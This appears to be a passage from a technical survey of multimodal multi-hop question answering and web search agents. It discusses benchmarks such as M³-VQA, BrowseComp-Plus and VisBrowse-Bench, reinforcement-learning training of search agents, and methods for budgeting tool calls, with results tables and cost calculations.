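*M³-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents 13,125 questions about pictures, most of which involve several people or things and several hops. One picture shows a stadium, and the question asks which country the sport played there comes from. The model has to recognize the Aveiro Municipal Stadium in Portugal, find out that it is a football stadium, and then look up where football began.

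The scoring gives partial credit for lists. If P is the set of answers the model gives and G is the gold set, the score is |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, the number of answers in both sets divided by the number in either. If the gold set has two answers and the model gives one of them and one wrong answer, it scores 1/3.

To find out where models fail, Ma, Guo and colleagues gave seven of them increasing amounts of help:

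| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 15.6% |
| The question and the picture | 24.5% |
| The same, plus the names of the relevant entities | 34.7% |
| The same, plus the Wikipedia sections with the evidence | 45.1% |
| The exact sentences instead of whole sections | 49.9% |

Names alone added 10.2 points, so recognition is a difficulty. This figure may overstate that difficulty because the names belong to the articles that contain the evidence. In the stadium question, they would include football, which would also reveal the second hop.

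Even when given the exact sentences they needed, the models got only about half of the credit, and the best got 58.7%. Their remaining errors can't come from failing to recognize the picture or find the facts. Some may come from strict scoring or faulty questions, but accuracy also fell as the number of hops or entities rose, so combining the evidence seems to be at least as large a problem as seeing it.

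Search tools recovered only part of the missing information. Ma, Guo and colleagues tested a simple search that used the whole question and picture, and an agent that used GPT-4o to plan, cut the picture into objects and searched for each one. The seven models averaged 27.8% with the simple search and 31.6% with the agent. Six of the seven did better with just the correct names and no search.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMAgent-R²*, try to improve recognition directly. A search tool that compares whole pictures often confuses similar buildings or species, so they train a model to check the results:

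1. The tool returns the five encyclopedia pictures most similar to the one in the question, with their names.
2. The model compares the pictures and either chooses a match or rejects all five.
3. After a rejection, the tool returns the next five. The model can reject twice, so it sees up to 15 candidates.
4. The model searches for text about its choice and answers the question.

During training, the model receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right entity and 0.2 for correctly rejecting a set that doesn't contain it. It also receives rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format.

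The table shows how often the search tool and the trained model identified the pictured entity. MMhops questions need three or four steps. The comparison questions involve several pictures, and the model has to identify each one.

| Benchmark | First search result correct | Model's choice correct | Correct entity among 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-VQA | 15.4% | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| InfoSeek | 53.7% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
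| MMhops, chains | 50.1% | 55.7% | 78.4% |
| MMhops, comparisons | 32.1% | 36.8% | 70.4% |

On E-VQA, which uses two million Wikipedia pages, the main limit is the search, which usually doesn't include the right entity among its candidates. On MMhops comparisons, the candidates usually include the right entity, but the model often fails to pick it out.

Most of the benefit comes from comparing pictures. In a smaller training run on InfoSeek, comparison raised answer accuracy from 40.2% to 44.3%, and adding rejection raised it to 45.5%. Allowing a third rejection reduced it to 44.8%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the extra pictures filling the context.

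The system answered 67.2% of MMhops chain questions and 39.8% of comparisons correctly, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54.0% and 29.4%. It had an advantage because it was trained on similar questions from the same benchmark. On E-VQA, it answered 54.2% of questions correctly but identified the entity in only 29.5%. So for at least 24.7% of the questions, it gave an acceptable answer without correctly identifying the entity. It may have remembered the answer, or chosen a similar species for which the answer was the same.

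Images remain a weak point, especially when a model has to identify which of many similar things an image shows. However, Qwen3-VL-8B read images of tables at least as well as text. All of these tests used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

### When correct replies don't fit together

Even if every tool reads its source correctly, the model can make mistakes when it combines the results. One cause is that sources use different names for the same thing. If an image tool returns "Junie Moon" for Piazza's film and the table has the full title, *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*, an exact-match search of the table finds nothing.

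Counts can also go wrong when sources use different names for the same thing. One M³-VQA question asks which country is the most common origin of the cats in a picture and the Siamese breed. The answer is America. If one source gives "America" for a pictured cat and another gives "United States", a program that only compares words finds no repeated country. Ma, Guo and colleagues linked each name in their dataset to a Wikidata identifier to avoid this problem, and people checked the uncertain cases. A model that reads new sources has to make these links itself.

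A model can retrieve two correct numbers that can't be meaningfully compared. For example, the World Bank reports agricultural land both as an area and as a percentage of a country's land, and a model might take one figure from each series. Ferguson and colleagues removed the percentage versions to keep their questions clear, so their results don't show how often models make this mistake.

Different quantities may also have the same unit and similar names. In the nuclear reports that Jeon and colleagues used, a pressurizer region has a volume of 578 cubic feet and its cylindrical section has a volume of 487 cubic feet. A model that takes these figures from different tables may wrongly treat them as contradictory.

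Dates cause similar trouble, for example when a table gives the year a building opened and an article gives the year its construction ended. M³-VQA and InfoSeek accept answers that are one year off. This tolerance is reasonable for a final answer, but a one-year error at an earlier hop can reverse the result of a comparison.

A system can also be too confident because several agents agree. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

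0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

so a majority vote is better than a single agent. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no information.

MAMMQA is probably somewhere in between. Its three answering agents are one model called three times with the same instructions but different starting points. Two of them look at the original images, so they can correct a bad list of facts from the first step. But if the model can't read a particular poster, all three agents may make the same mistake, and the aggregator can't check the poster.

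Anvekar and colleagues don't report how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. Measuring this, and repeating the test with three different models, would show how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer.

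## Searching the web

MultiModalQA supplies the evidence with each question, but a model has to find it on the open web. A search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches, reads the results and decides what to do next until it answers.

### The search-and-browse cycle

Search agents commonly have one tool for searching and another for opening pages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, describe a typical agent, which works like this:

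1. The model writes a query.
2. The search tool returns a list of results, each with a title, a short extract (a snippet) and a web address.
3. The model chooses a page and sends its address to the browse tool. If nothing in the list looks useful, it goes back to step 1.
4. The browse tool returns the text of the page, which enters the context.
5. The model writes a new query, opens another page or answers.

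Some agents also have tools for images. *VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how one such agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, handled a question about the poster for the film *Iron Man*. The person at the top right of the poster starred in an acclaimed 2023 film. The character at the center of that film's poster talks to someone by a lake in Princeton. The agent had to find out who played the character dressed in black in that scene.

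The agent cropped the poster and identified Robert Downey Jr. It then searched for his acclaimed 2023 film, and the results pointed to *Oppenheimer*. An image search returned copies of the film's poster, with Cillian Murphy as Oppenheimer at the center. Another text search returned a snippet naming Tom Conti as Albert Einstein, the other man at the lake. None of the snippets described the men's clothes, so the agent searched for pictures of the scene and opened a page about it.

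The model had named *Oppenheimer*, Murphy and Conti from memory before its first text search, so most of the searching only confirmed information it already had. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 27.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly.

### BrowseComp and its fixed collection

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of search agents. It has 1,266 hard questions with short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT at the time could not solve them, with or without browsing. A question might give five vague facts about an unnamed person. None makes a good search query, but an agent with a candidate answer can check it against each fact.

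BrowseComp supplies no web pages, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the evidence or misread it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a version with a fixed collection of documents:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer, and it searched the web for pages that supported each clue.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and were sufficient to answer the question. They also marked the pages that contained the answer.
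3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a program collected up to 100 Google results for each query to serve as distractors.

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 76 distractors and 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer. The other 436 BrowseComp questions were left out, mostly because o3 returned no usable evidence, a page would not download, or the students could not complete the evidence. The omitted questions are probably harder than average, so BrowseComp-Plus may be somewhat easier than the original.

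### Where the evidence gets lost

An agent can lose the evidence at any step of the cycle, starting with the query. When Chen, Ma and colleagues used the whole question as the query, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that compares meanings, returned on average only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results. BM25, an older method that matches words, returned 1.2%. An agent therefore has to write many narrower queries, and a better retriever makes this easier. Replacing BM25 with the Qwen retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and slightly reduced its searches, from 23.2 to 21.7 per question.

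The result list leaves out most of each page. In the main experiments, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, at most about a tenth of the average document's 5,179 words. For 13.5% of the questions, this preview cut off the answer in every document that contained it.

A full browse tool solves this problem only if the agent opens the right page. The fact it needs may be in a table far down the page, and the snippet may give no hint of it, so the agent may never open the page even when it appears in the search results. On BrowseComp, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question but opened only 1.4 pages.

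Opening a few more pages can improve accuracy. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, it opened an average of 1.85 documents per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B opened only 0.27 per question and gained 1.3 percentage points.

The browse tool can also leave out useful information. In VisBrowse-Bench, a language model reads each page and returns only conclusions relevant to the agent's current query. If the query is about who directed a film, the summary may omit the release date, which could matter two hops later.

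*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many search systems also drop images and pass on only the text of what they find. The paper's system stores every returned image under a label, so the model can look at it again. With this system, Kimi K2.6's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 21.9% to 58.4%. But the system also provides search tools and repairs faulty calls, so the images may account for only part of the gain.

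One of those benchmarks, Vistarget-Bench, helps separate failures to find an image from failures to read it. Each of its 150 questions has a hidden target image, and the agent must say which image supports its answer. An agent that picks the target image but answers wrongly has probably misread it.

Finally, retrieved documents fill up the model's context, the limited amount of text it can accept. Ten average documents from BrowseComp-Plus contain about 52,000 words. Even when Qwen3-32B received just the evidence documents, they were too long for it on 50 of the 830 questions. Some agents, such as BATS by Liu, Wang and colleagues, make room by replacing old material with a summary. If the summary omits a detail the agent needs, the agent has to find the page again, which a limit on tool calls may prevent.

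Chen, Ma and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these losses by giving two models all the evidence documents directly:

| Model | Searching with BM25 | Searching with the Qwen retriever | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Most failures on these questions therefore came from not getting the evidence, rather than from being unable to use it. The test may exaggerate this a little because the models received no distractors. On M³-VQA, by contrast, models got only about half of the credit even with the exact sentences they needed. BrowseComp's questions are easy to check by design, so having the right pages helps much more.

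### Live web or fixed collection

A test on the live web is more realistic because the agent uses a real search engine and gets the same pages as an ordinary user. But pages and rankings change, so two laboratories that run the same test a month apart may get different results for reasons unrelated to their models. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the same trade-off between realism and repeatability. The benchmark's answers may also leak onto the web.

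Live searches also cost money, which leads some researchers to test on fewer questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 120 BrowseComp questions, and *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses a random sample of 200 because of limits on its search service. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

With a fixed collection, every agent searches the same documents, and researchers can measure how much of the marked evidence it finds, though this measure can be too low because an unmarked document may also contain the answer. A small collection also makes searching easier. When Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the Qwen retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With BM25 it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because a larger collection gives BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is.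 The Qwen retriever still did better than BM25, as it had on the smaller collection.

Newer tests use much larger collections. *CORE* (2026) evaluates agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents, taken from an existing web collection. The test keeps only questions for which the collection has documents supporting every hop. The collection is closer to the scale of the web and the test is still repeatable, but the documents don't change as real pages do.

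### Learning to search from rewards

A prompt is enough to make a capable model follow the search-and-browse cycle, but developers can also train a model to search well. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, do this with reinforcement learning. The model practices on questions with known answers:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a query between two special markers.
2. A program runs the search and inserts the results into the text between another pair of markers.
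3. The model reasons again and writes either a new query or a final answer, which has its own markers. If it writes neither, the program adds a sentence telling it to think again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. The model receives a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the gold answer, and 0 if not.

The model gets no separate reward for good queries or for using the markers correctly, so it learns which queries are useful from comparisons between attempts. In GRPO, one of the two training algorithms in the study, the model tries each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of five attempts succeed, the average is 0.4, so a successful attempt is 0.6 above it and a failed one is 0.4 below. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts, including their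 queries, more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. If all five attempts fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns little from very hard questions.

Much of the text in an attempt comes from the search engine. If training treated this text like the model's own, the model would also learn to produce or avoid the wording of the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues therefore leave it out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If L(t) is the loss for token t, the loss for an attempt is

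Σ I(t) L(t) / Σ I(t),

where I(t) is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. The model still reads the retrieved text and can use it in later steps.

On seven question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, this training improved average results over methods that searched without it by a relative 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trains a model to search without showing it examples of reasoning steps.

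These skills don't transfer well to much longer searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 made only 1.7 searches per question with the Qwen retriever and answered 10.4% correctly, the same as the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. This is probably because its training questions rarely needed more than a few searches. In *CAFE*, the full training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match (EM) score on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4 to 7.7.

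A reward for the final answer also can't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on evidence. Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, address this before reinforcement learning begins. Their agent, which can search with images as well as text, first learns to imitate trajectories written by GPT-4o. They keep a trajectory only if it reaches the right answer, makes at least three tool calls and passes a check of each step by GPT-4o. In the reinforcement learning that follows, however, the reward again depends mainly on the final answer:

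reward = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × accuracy.

### Training in a simulated web

Training on harder questions takes many more searches, sometimes hundreds in a single attempt. *DR Tulu* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter research agent, trained with live Google results, downloaded pages and a search tool for scientific papers. In late 2026, Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, replaced live search with a local collection of pages. They build this simulated environment as follows:

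1. Start with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or questions from users.
2. A research agent explores the documents from each seed and writes a training question, together with a way to check the answer.
3. The system predicts what an agent would search for when answering the question, runs those searches on the real web once, and saves the pages.
4. During training, the agent searches only the saved collection.

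Chen, Faria and colleagues built one environment for general web search, one for finance and one for science. They compared training in these environments with training on the live web:

| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

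The untrained model scored 27.5%, so both kinds of training helped, and the cheaper one did at least as well as the other. It saves only on search fees, so developers still have to pay for the computers that train the model.

With the same training questions, a collection of pages that included the predicted search results worked better than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, which Search-R1 had used. Agents trained with a weaker retriever also did better on the live web than those trained with a stronger one. They searched more persistently, perhaps because their first query had failed more often in training.

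The final model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters and was trained only with reinforcement learning, without imitating a stronger model. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, where the best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times as large, averaged less than a point higher than DR-Tulu2-4B.

### Searching with images

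BrowseComp-VL, which Geng and colleagues released with WebWatcher, adds pictures to BrowseComp-style questions. It has 199 easier questions that name the relevant people or things, and 200 harder ones that describe them only vaguely. The harder questions come from a mostly automatic process:

1. A program starts from a Wikipedia page and follows three links, then three links from each of those pages, and then three more from each of the next. This gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 pages.
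2. GPT-4o writes a question about a chain of connected pages, then replaces details such as names and exact dates with vague descriptions.
3. GPT-4o replaces the name of one thing with a phrase such as "the object in the image", and the program attaches a photograph from the web.
4. GPT-4o rejects questions where the picture doesn't fit or the name is still visible.

Zhang, Su and colleagues object that an agent can often send the photograph to an image search, get the name, and do the rest with text alone. Each question in their VisBrowse-Bench therefore requires at least two pieces of visual evidence and three hops. Experts wrote the 169 questions, and two experts solved each one independently. In the *Iron Man* example, the agent needs to identify Downey and also know what the men at the lake are wearing.

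The agents have five tools. Text search and image search take a written query, while reverse image search takes a picture and finds similar ones. The other two tools crop an image and visit a web page. The table compares each model's accuracy with only text search and page visits to its accuracy with all five tools. It also shows how each model divided its calls among them.

| Model | Accuracy, text tools | Accuracy, all tools | Text search | Image search | Reverse image search | Cropping | Page visits |
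|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.6% | 47.6% | 25% | 18% | 17% | 18% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 56% | 19% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 38.5% | 40.2% | 73% | 9% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 37.9% | 39.1% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 27.8% | 32.5% | 57% | 24% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 28.4% | 41% | 8% | 19% | 1% | 31% |
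| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7% | 26.6% | 44% | 20% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.6% | 23.1% | 46% | 6% | 32% | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 20.7% | 45% | 12% | 18% | 4% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.3% | 29% | 8% | 29% | 5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 47% | 43% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

Zhang, Su and colleagues point out that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, divided its calls fairly evenly among the tools. It also cropped images far more often than any other model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also spread its calls more evenly than most, came second to last and did better without the image tools. The two Gemini 3.0 models used text search for about three-quarters of their calls and still scored around 40%.

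They also attribute Kimi's large gain from the image tools to its frequent use of image search, but this is doubtful because Qwen3-VL-Plus used image search for a larger share of its calls and gained only 4.7 points, compared with Kimi's 19.5. Qwen3-VL-235B used it the most and had the lowest accuracy. What a model searches for and how well it reads the images it finds probably matter more than how often it uses each tool.

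Models that took more turns generally scored higher. The four highest-scoring models averaged between 8.6 and 12.7 turns per question, while most of the others averaged fewer than 7.5. Sonnet was the exception, averaging 10.9 turns but scoring poorly.

Many of the differences are also too small to mean much. With 169 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's gain from the image tools is about three questions.

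### Scores in 2026

Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. In the 2025 tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, simple agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.6% and 12.2%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents, according to company figures collected by R&D World (2026). Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, scored about the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%.

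The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,266 questions. But the two figures come from different companies, so differences in search tools or other test conditions may explain part of it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and described it in its *System Card* (2026). The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 90.8% on "agentic search", ahead of Fable 5. The test may be BrowseComp, but this isn't clear from the label.

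These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best current score may be higher, but BrowseComp has little room left to show progress. VisBrowse-Bench had much more room in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with 47.6%, though newer models probably score higher.

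## Limits on tool calls: what they do to accuracy and cost

Developers usually limit tool calls to keep a search agent from running up a large bill. An agent may stop long before it reaches the limit. Rajabzadeh and colleagues used only one limit, 12 calls, so their results don't show how a limit affects accuracy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues did vary the limit. If bᵢ is the limit for tool i and cᵢ(x) is the number of calls the agent makes to it on question x, then cᵢ(x) can't exceed bᵢ. The cost depends on the calls made, not on the calls allowed:

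cost(x) = token cost + Σ cᵢ(x) Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the price of one call to tool i, and the sum covers all the tools. The token cost is what the provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, with a discount for text the model processed in an earlier round.

Liu and colleagues set the price of each search or page visit at 0.1 cents. In one of their tests, an agent averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page visits per question, or about 1.6 cents in tool fees. The total cost was 9.9 cents per question, so tokens made up more than four-fifths of it. A call costs much more than its fee because the model also uses tokens to process the result and generate its next step.

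Limits from different studies aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues set a separate limit for each tool and count each query separately, even when the model sends several at once. Other researchers set one limit for all tools together, or count the final answer as one of the allowed actions.

### A larger budget that goes unused

Liu and colleagues tested a ReAct agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with and without Budget Tracker, which shows the model how much of its budget remains.

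| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches | Pages opened | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| Ordinary | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| Ordinary | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

The last column is the cost per question divided by the accuracy. At a limit of 10, for example, 100 questions cost $5.20 and produce 10.3 correct answers, so each correct answer costs about 50 cents.

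This average doesn't show how expensive the additional correct answers are. Raising the ordinary agent's limit from 10 to 100 adds $4.70 per 100 questions and yields 2.3 more correct answers, or about $2.04 each. Adding the tracker at a limit of 10 costs $1.60 more per 100 questions and yields 2.5 more correct answers, or 64 cents each.

These prices are rough because accuracy varies from run to run, by about 1.2 percentage points for the ordinary agent at a limit of 100. If the true gain from the larger limit were 1.2 points above or below the measured gain, each extra correct answer would cost between $1.34 and $4.27 with the ordinary agent and between $0.43 and $1.23 with the tracker. The tracker's accuracy of 12.8% is not meaningfully better than the ordinary agent's 12.6%, but the tracker costs about a third less.

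The larger limit did so little because the agent rarely came near it. With a limit of 30 searches, the agent used them all on only 9.2% of the questions. With a limit of 50 it did so on 0.8%, and with 100 on none. Liu and colleagues report that the agent stopped because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck, even though it still had room in its context.

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 30 searches per question at a limit of 100, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but answered only 10.0% of questions correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model needs fewer searches because it has more built-in knowledge. The number of calls is a poor guide to which of two models will be more accurate.

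### Telling the model how much is left

Budget Tracker adds a short message after every tool reply, stating how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The instructions at the start also recommend a strategy for each stage:

- With at least 70% of the budget left, send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages.
- With 30% to 70% left, send two or three more precise queries and open one or two pages.
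- With 10% to 30% left, send one narrow query and open at most one page.
- With less than 10% left, make another call only if it is essential.

The tracker gives the model advice as well as numbers. Liu and colleagues tested the two together, so the advice may account for some of the improvement.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models tested (the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4) on all three question sets. Many of these gains are close to the run-to-run spread, but improvement in all nine comparisons would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

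The tracker also led the agent to open more pages per search. At a limit of 10, the agent opened about 13 pages for every 100 searches with the tracker and about 8 without it, and the extra pages probably helped.

Knowing the budget seems to matter more when the limit is tight. In a test of Gemini 3 Flash on 500 programming tasks, agents with and without the tracker both made about 46 of the 50 calls allowed. The tracker raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. Fixing software is very different from answering questions, so a search agent may gain much less.

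A cruder method is to refuse the model's first answer. When the agent tried to finish, Liu and colleagues told it that it still had budget and should look at other sources. They repeated this until the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. The ordinary agent improved at first and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving for longer.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. The research agent in *W&D* (2026) receives a countdown, and a final message at the limit requires it to answer from whatever it has found. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes BAVT, a system that explores several lines of search until the budget is gone. If it has no answer by then, it must produce one from the most promising unfinished line. An agent without a rule like this may use its whole budget and return nothing, which a benchmark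 scores as a wrong answer.

### BATS: planning, checking and trying again

Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a fuller system that includes the tracker. BATS takes a question and a limit for each tool, and returns one answer.

1. The model sorts the clues in the question into two kinds. Broad clues, such as a person's profession, are useful for finding candidates. Narrow clues are better for checking a candidate later.
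2. It writes a plan as a branching checklist, and marks each step as pending, done, partly done or failed. Failed steps stay on the list so that the model doesn't repeat them.
3. It searches and opens pages, with the remaining budget in view.
4. When it proposes an answer, it checks the answer against every clue and labels each clue satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. It then accepts the answer, continues on the same path or abandons the path. The choice depends partly on how much budget remains.
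6. After accepting an answer or abandoning a path, it writes a summary of what it learned and starts a new attempt.
7. When the budget for either tool runs out, a model picks the best of the accepted answers. If there are none, the system returns the last answer it proposed.

The table compares BATS with the ordinary agent when each tool is limited to 100 calls. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions in Chinese. HLE-Search has 200 questions chosen from a very difficult academic test because they require searching.

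| Model | BrowseComp, ordinary / BATS | BrowseComp-ZH, ordinary / BATS | HLE-Search, ordinary / BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% / 24.6% | 31.5% / 46.0% | 20.5% / 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% / 19.1% | 29.1% / 41.5% | 20.5% / 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% / 14.3% | 26.5% / 34.3% | 14.7% / 19.5% |

With the same limit on tool calls, BATS cost far more than the ordinary agent. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the ordinary agent. The cost per correct answer was $4.47 for BATS and 79 cents for the ordinary agent. Each correct answer BATS added beyond the ordinary agent's total cost about $8.30.

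### Where the gain comes from

To compare BATS fairly with an ordinary agent, Liu and colleagues gave both the same budget. They ran the ordinary agent repeatedly on each question until it had used up that budget, and then took its most common answer. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate at every budget they tried, and also when they matched the two on total cost.

The figures are clearer for BrowseComp-ZH, where a version of BATS that stops at the first answer it accepts reached just over 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, or roughly 62 cents per correct answer. Repeated runs of the ordinary agent cost more than 50 cents per question to reach a similar accuracy.

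Majority voting is a fairly weak baseline, though, because its runs share no information and each may follow the same dead end. BATS instead starts each new attempt from a summary of the earlier ones. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* that separate runs waste money by repeating calls, while one long run tends to explore too little. Their system divides the budget between the two approaches.

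To see which parts of BATS mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the version that stops at the first accepted answer:

| Version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first accepted answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| Without planning | 17.0% | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| Without checking | 15.4% | 37.7% | 22.0% |
| Without either | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.5% |

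On BrowseComp, the full system's 12-point gain has three parts. The tracker raises accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, and planning and checking raise it to 18.7%. Further attempts after the system accepts its first answer account for about half of the gain, raising accuracy to 24.6%.

This also shows that the checking step is unreliable, because continuing after an approved answer can only help if that answer was wrong. Apart from chance differences between runs, BATS must have approved a wrong answer on at least 5.9% of the questions and then found the right one later. A developer who saves money by stopping at the first approved answer will leave such errors uncorrected.

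Still, the version that stops early makes better use of a larger limit than the ordinary agent does. On BrowseComp-ZH, the early-stopping version's accuracy rose from 29.8% at a limit of three calls per tool to 37.4% at a limit of 200. The ordinary agent's accuracy never exceeded 30.7%, and it opened fewer than one page for every ten questions.

### Scoring each action by its value and cost

BATS lets the model decide how to use the remaining budget. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) move this decision to ordinary code outside the model. At each step, their controller compares three actions: searching, splitting the question, and answering. Splitting also uses a search, but the model must first name the missing link between two hops and then search for it.

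For each action k, the controller calculates

u(k) = Δ(k) + Ψ(k) − Π(k)

score(k) = max(0, u(k)) / (d(k) + ε).

- Δ(k) is the progress expected from the action, based on a language model's assessment of the search so far.
- Ψ(k) reflects the structure of the problem. A missing bridge entity raises the value of splitting, and weak evidence lowers the value of answering.
- Π(k) is a penalty that makes searching and splitting less attractive as the budget shrinks.
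- d(k) is the cost of the action, adjusted for the remaining budget, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The penalty depends on whichever is scarcer, calls or tokens. The controller calculates budget pressure as 1 minus the smaller of the share of calls left and the share of tokens left. Suppose the limits are two calls and 200 tokens, and the agent has used one call and 140 tokens. Half of the calls and 30% of the tokens remain, so the pressure is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

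Fixed rules then adjust the scores. They can block an answer that has too little support, for example, or require a minimum amount of searching on a multi-hop question. The model then receives an instruction to take the action with the highest score. After the search, another set of rules may correct the form of the answer without further calls. In one case, these rules changed the answer for an ice hockey arena's capacity from "3,677" to "3,677 seated". A change like this can improve the exact-match (EM) score without adding any knowledge.

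Fang and colleagues tested the controller on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, with four very tight pairs of limits. A question counts as a failure if the system exceeds either limit. The token limit covers text the model writes but not text it reads, so it only partly measures cost. The table shows F1 with Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four benchmarks and multiplied by 100.

| System | 1 call, 100 tokens | 2 calls, 200 tokens | 2 calls, 300 tokens | 3 calls, 500 tokens |
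|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 16.3 | 41.8 | 50.5 | 58.8 |
| BATS | 2.5 | 5.8 | 52.5 | 57.8 |
| BAVT | 14.5 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| AFlow | 3.0 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 43.0 |
| Search-o1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 36.5 |

Across the 16 combinations of benchmark and limit, the controller had the highest F1 in seven and tied for the highest in two.

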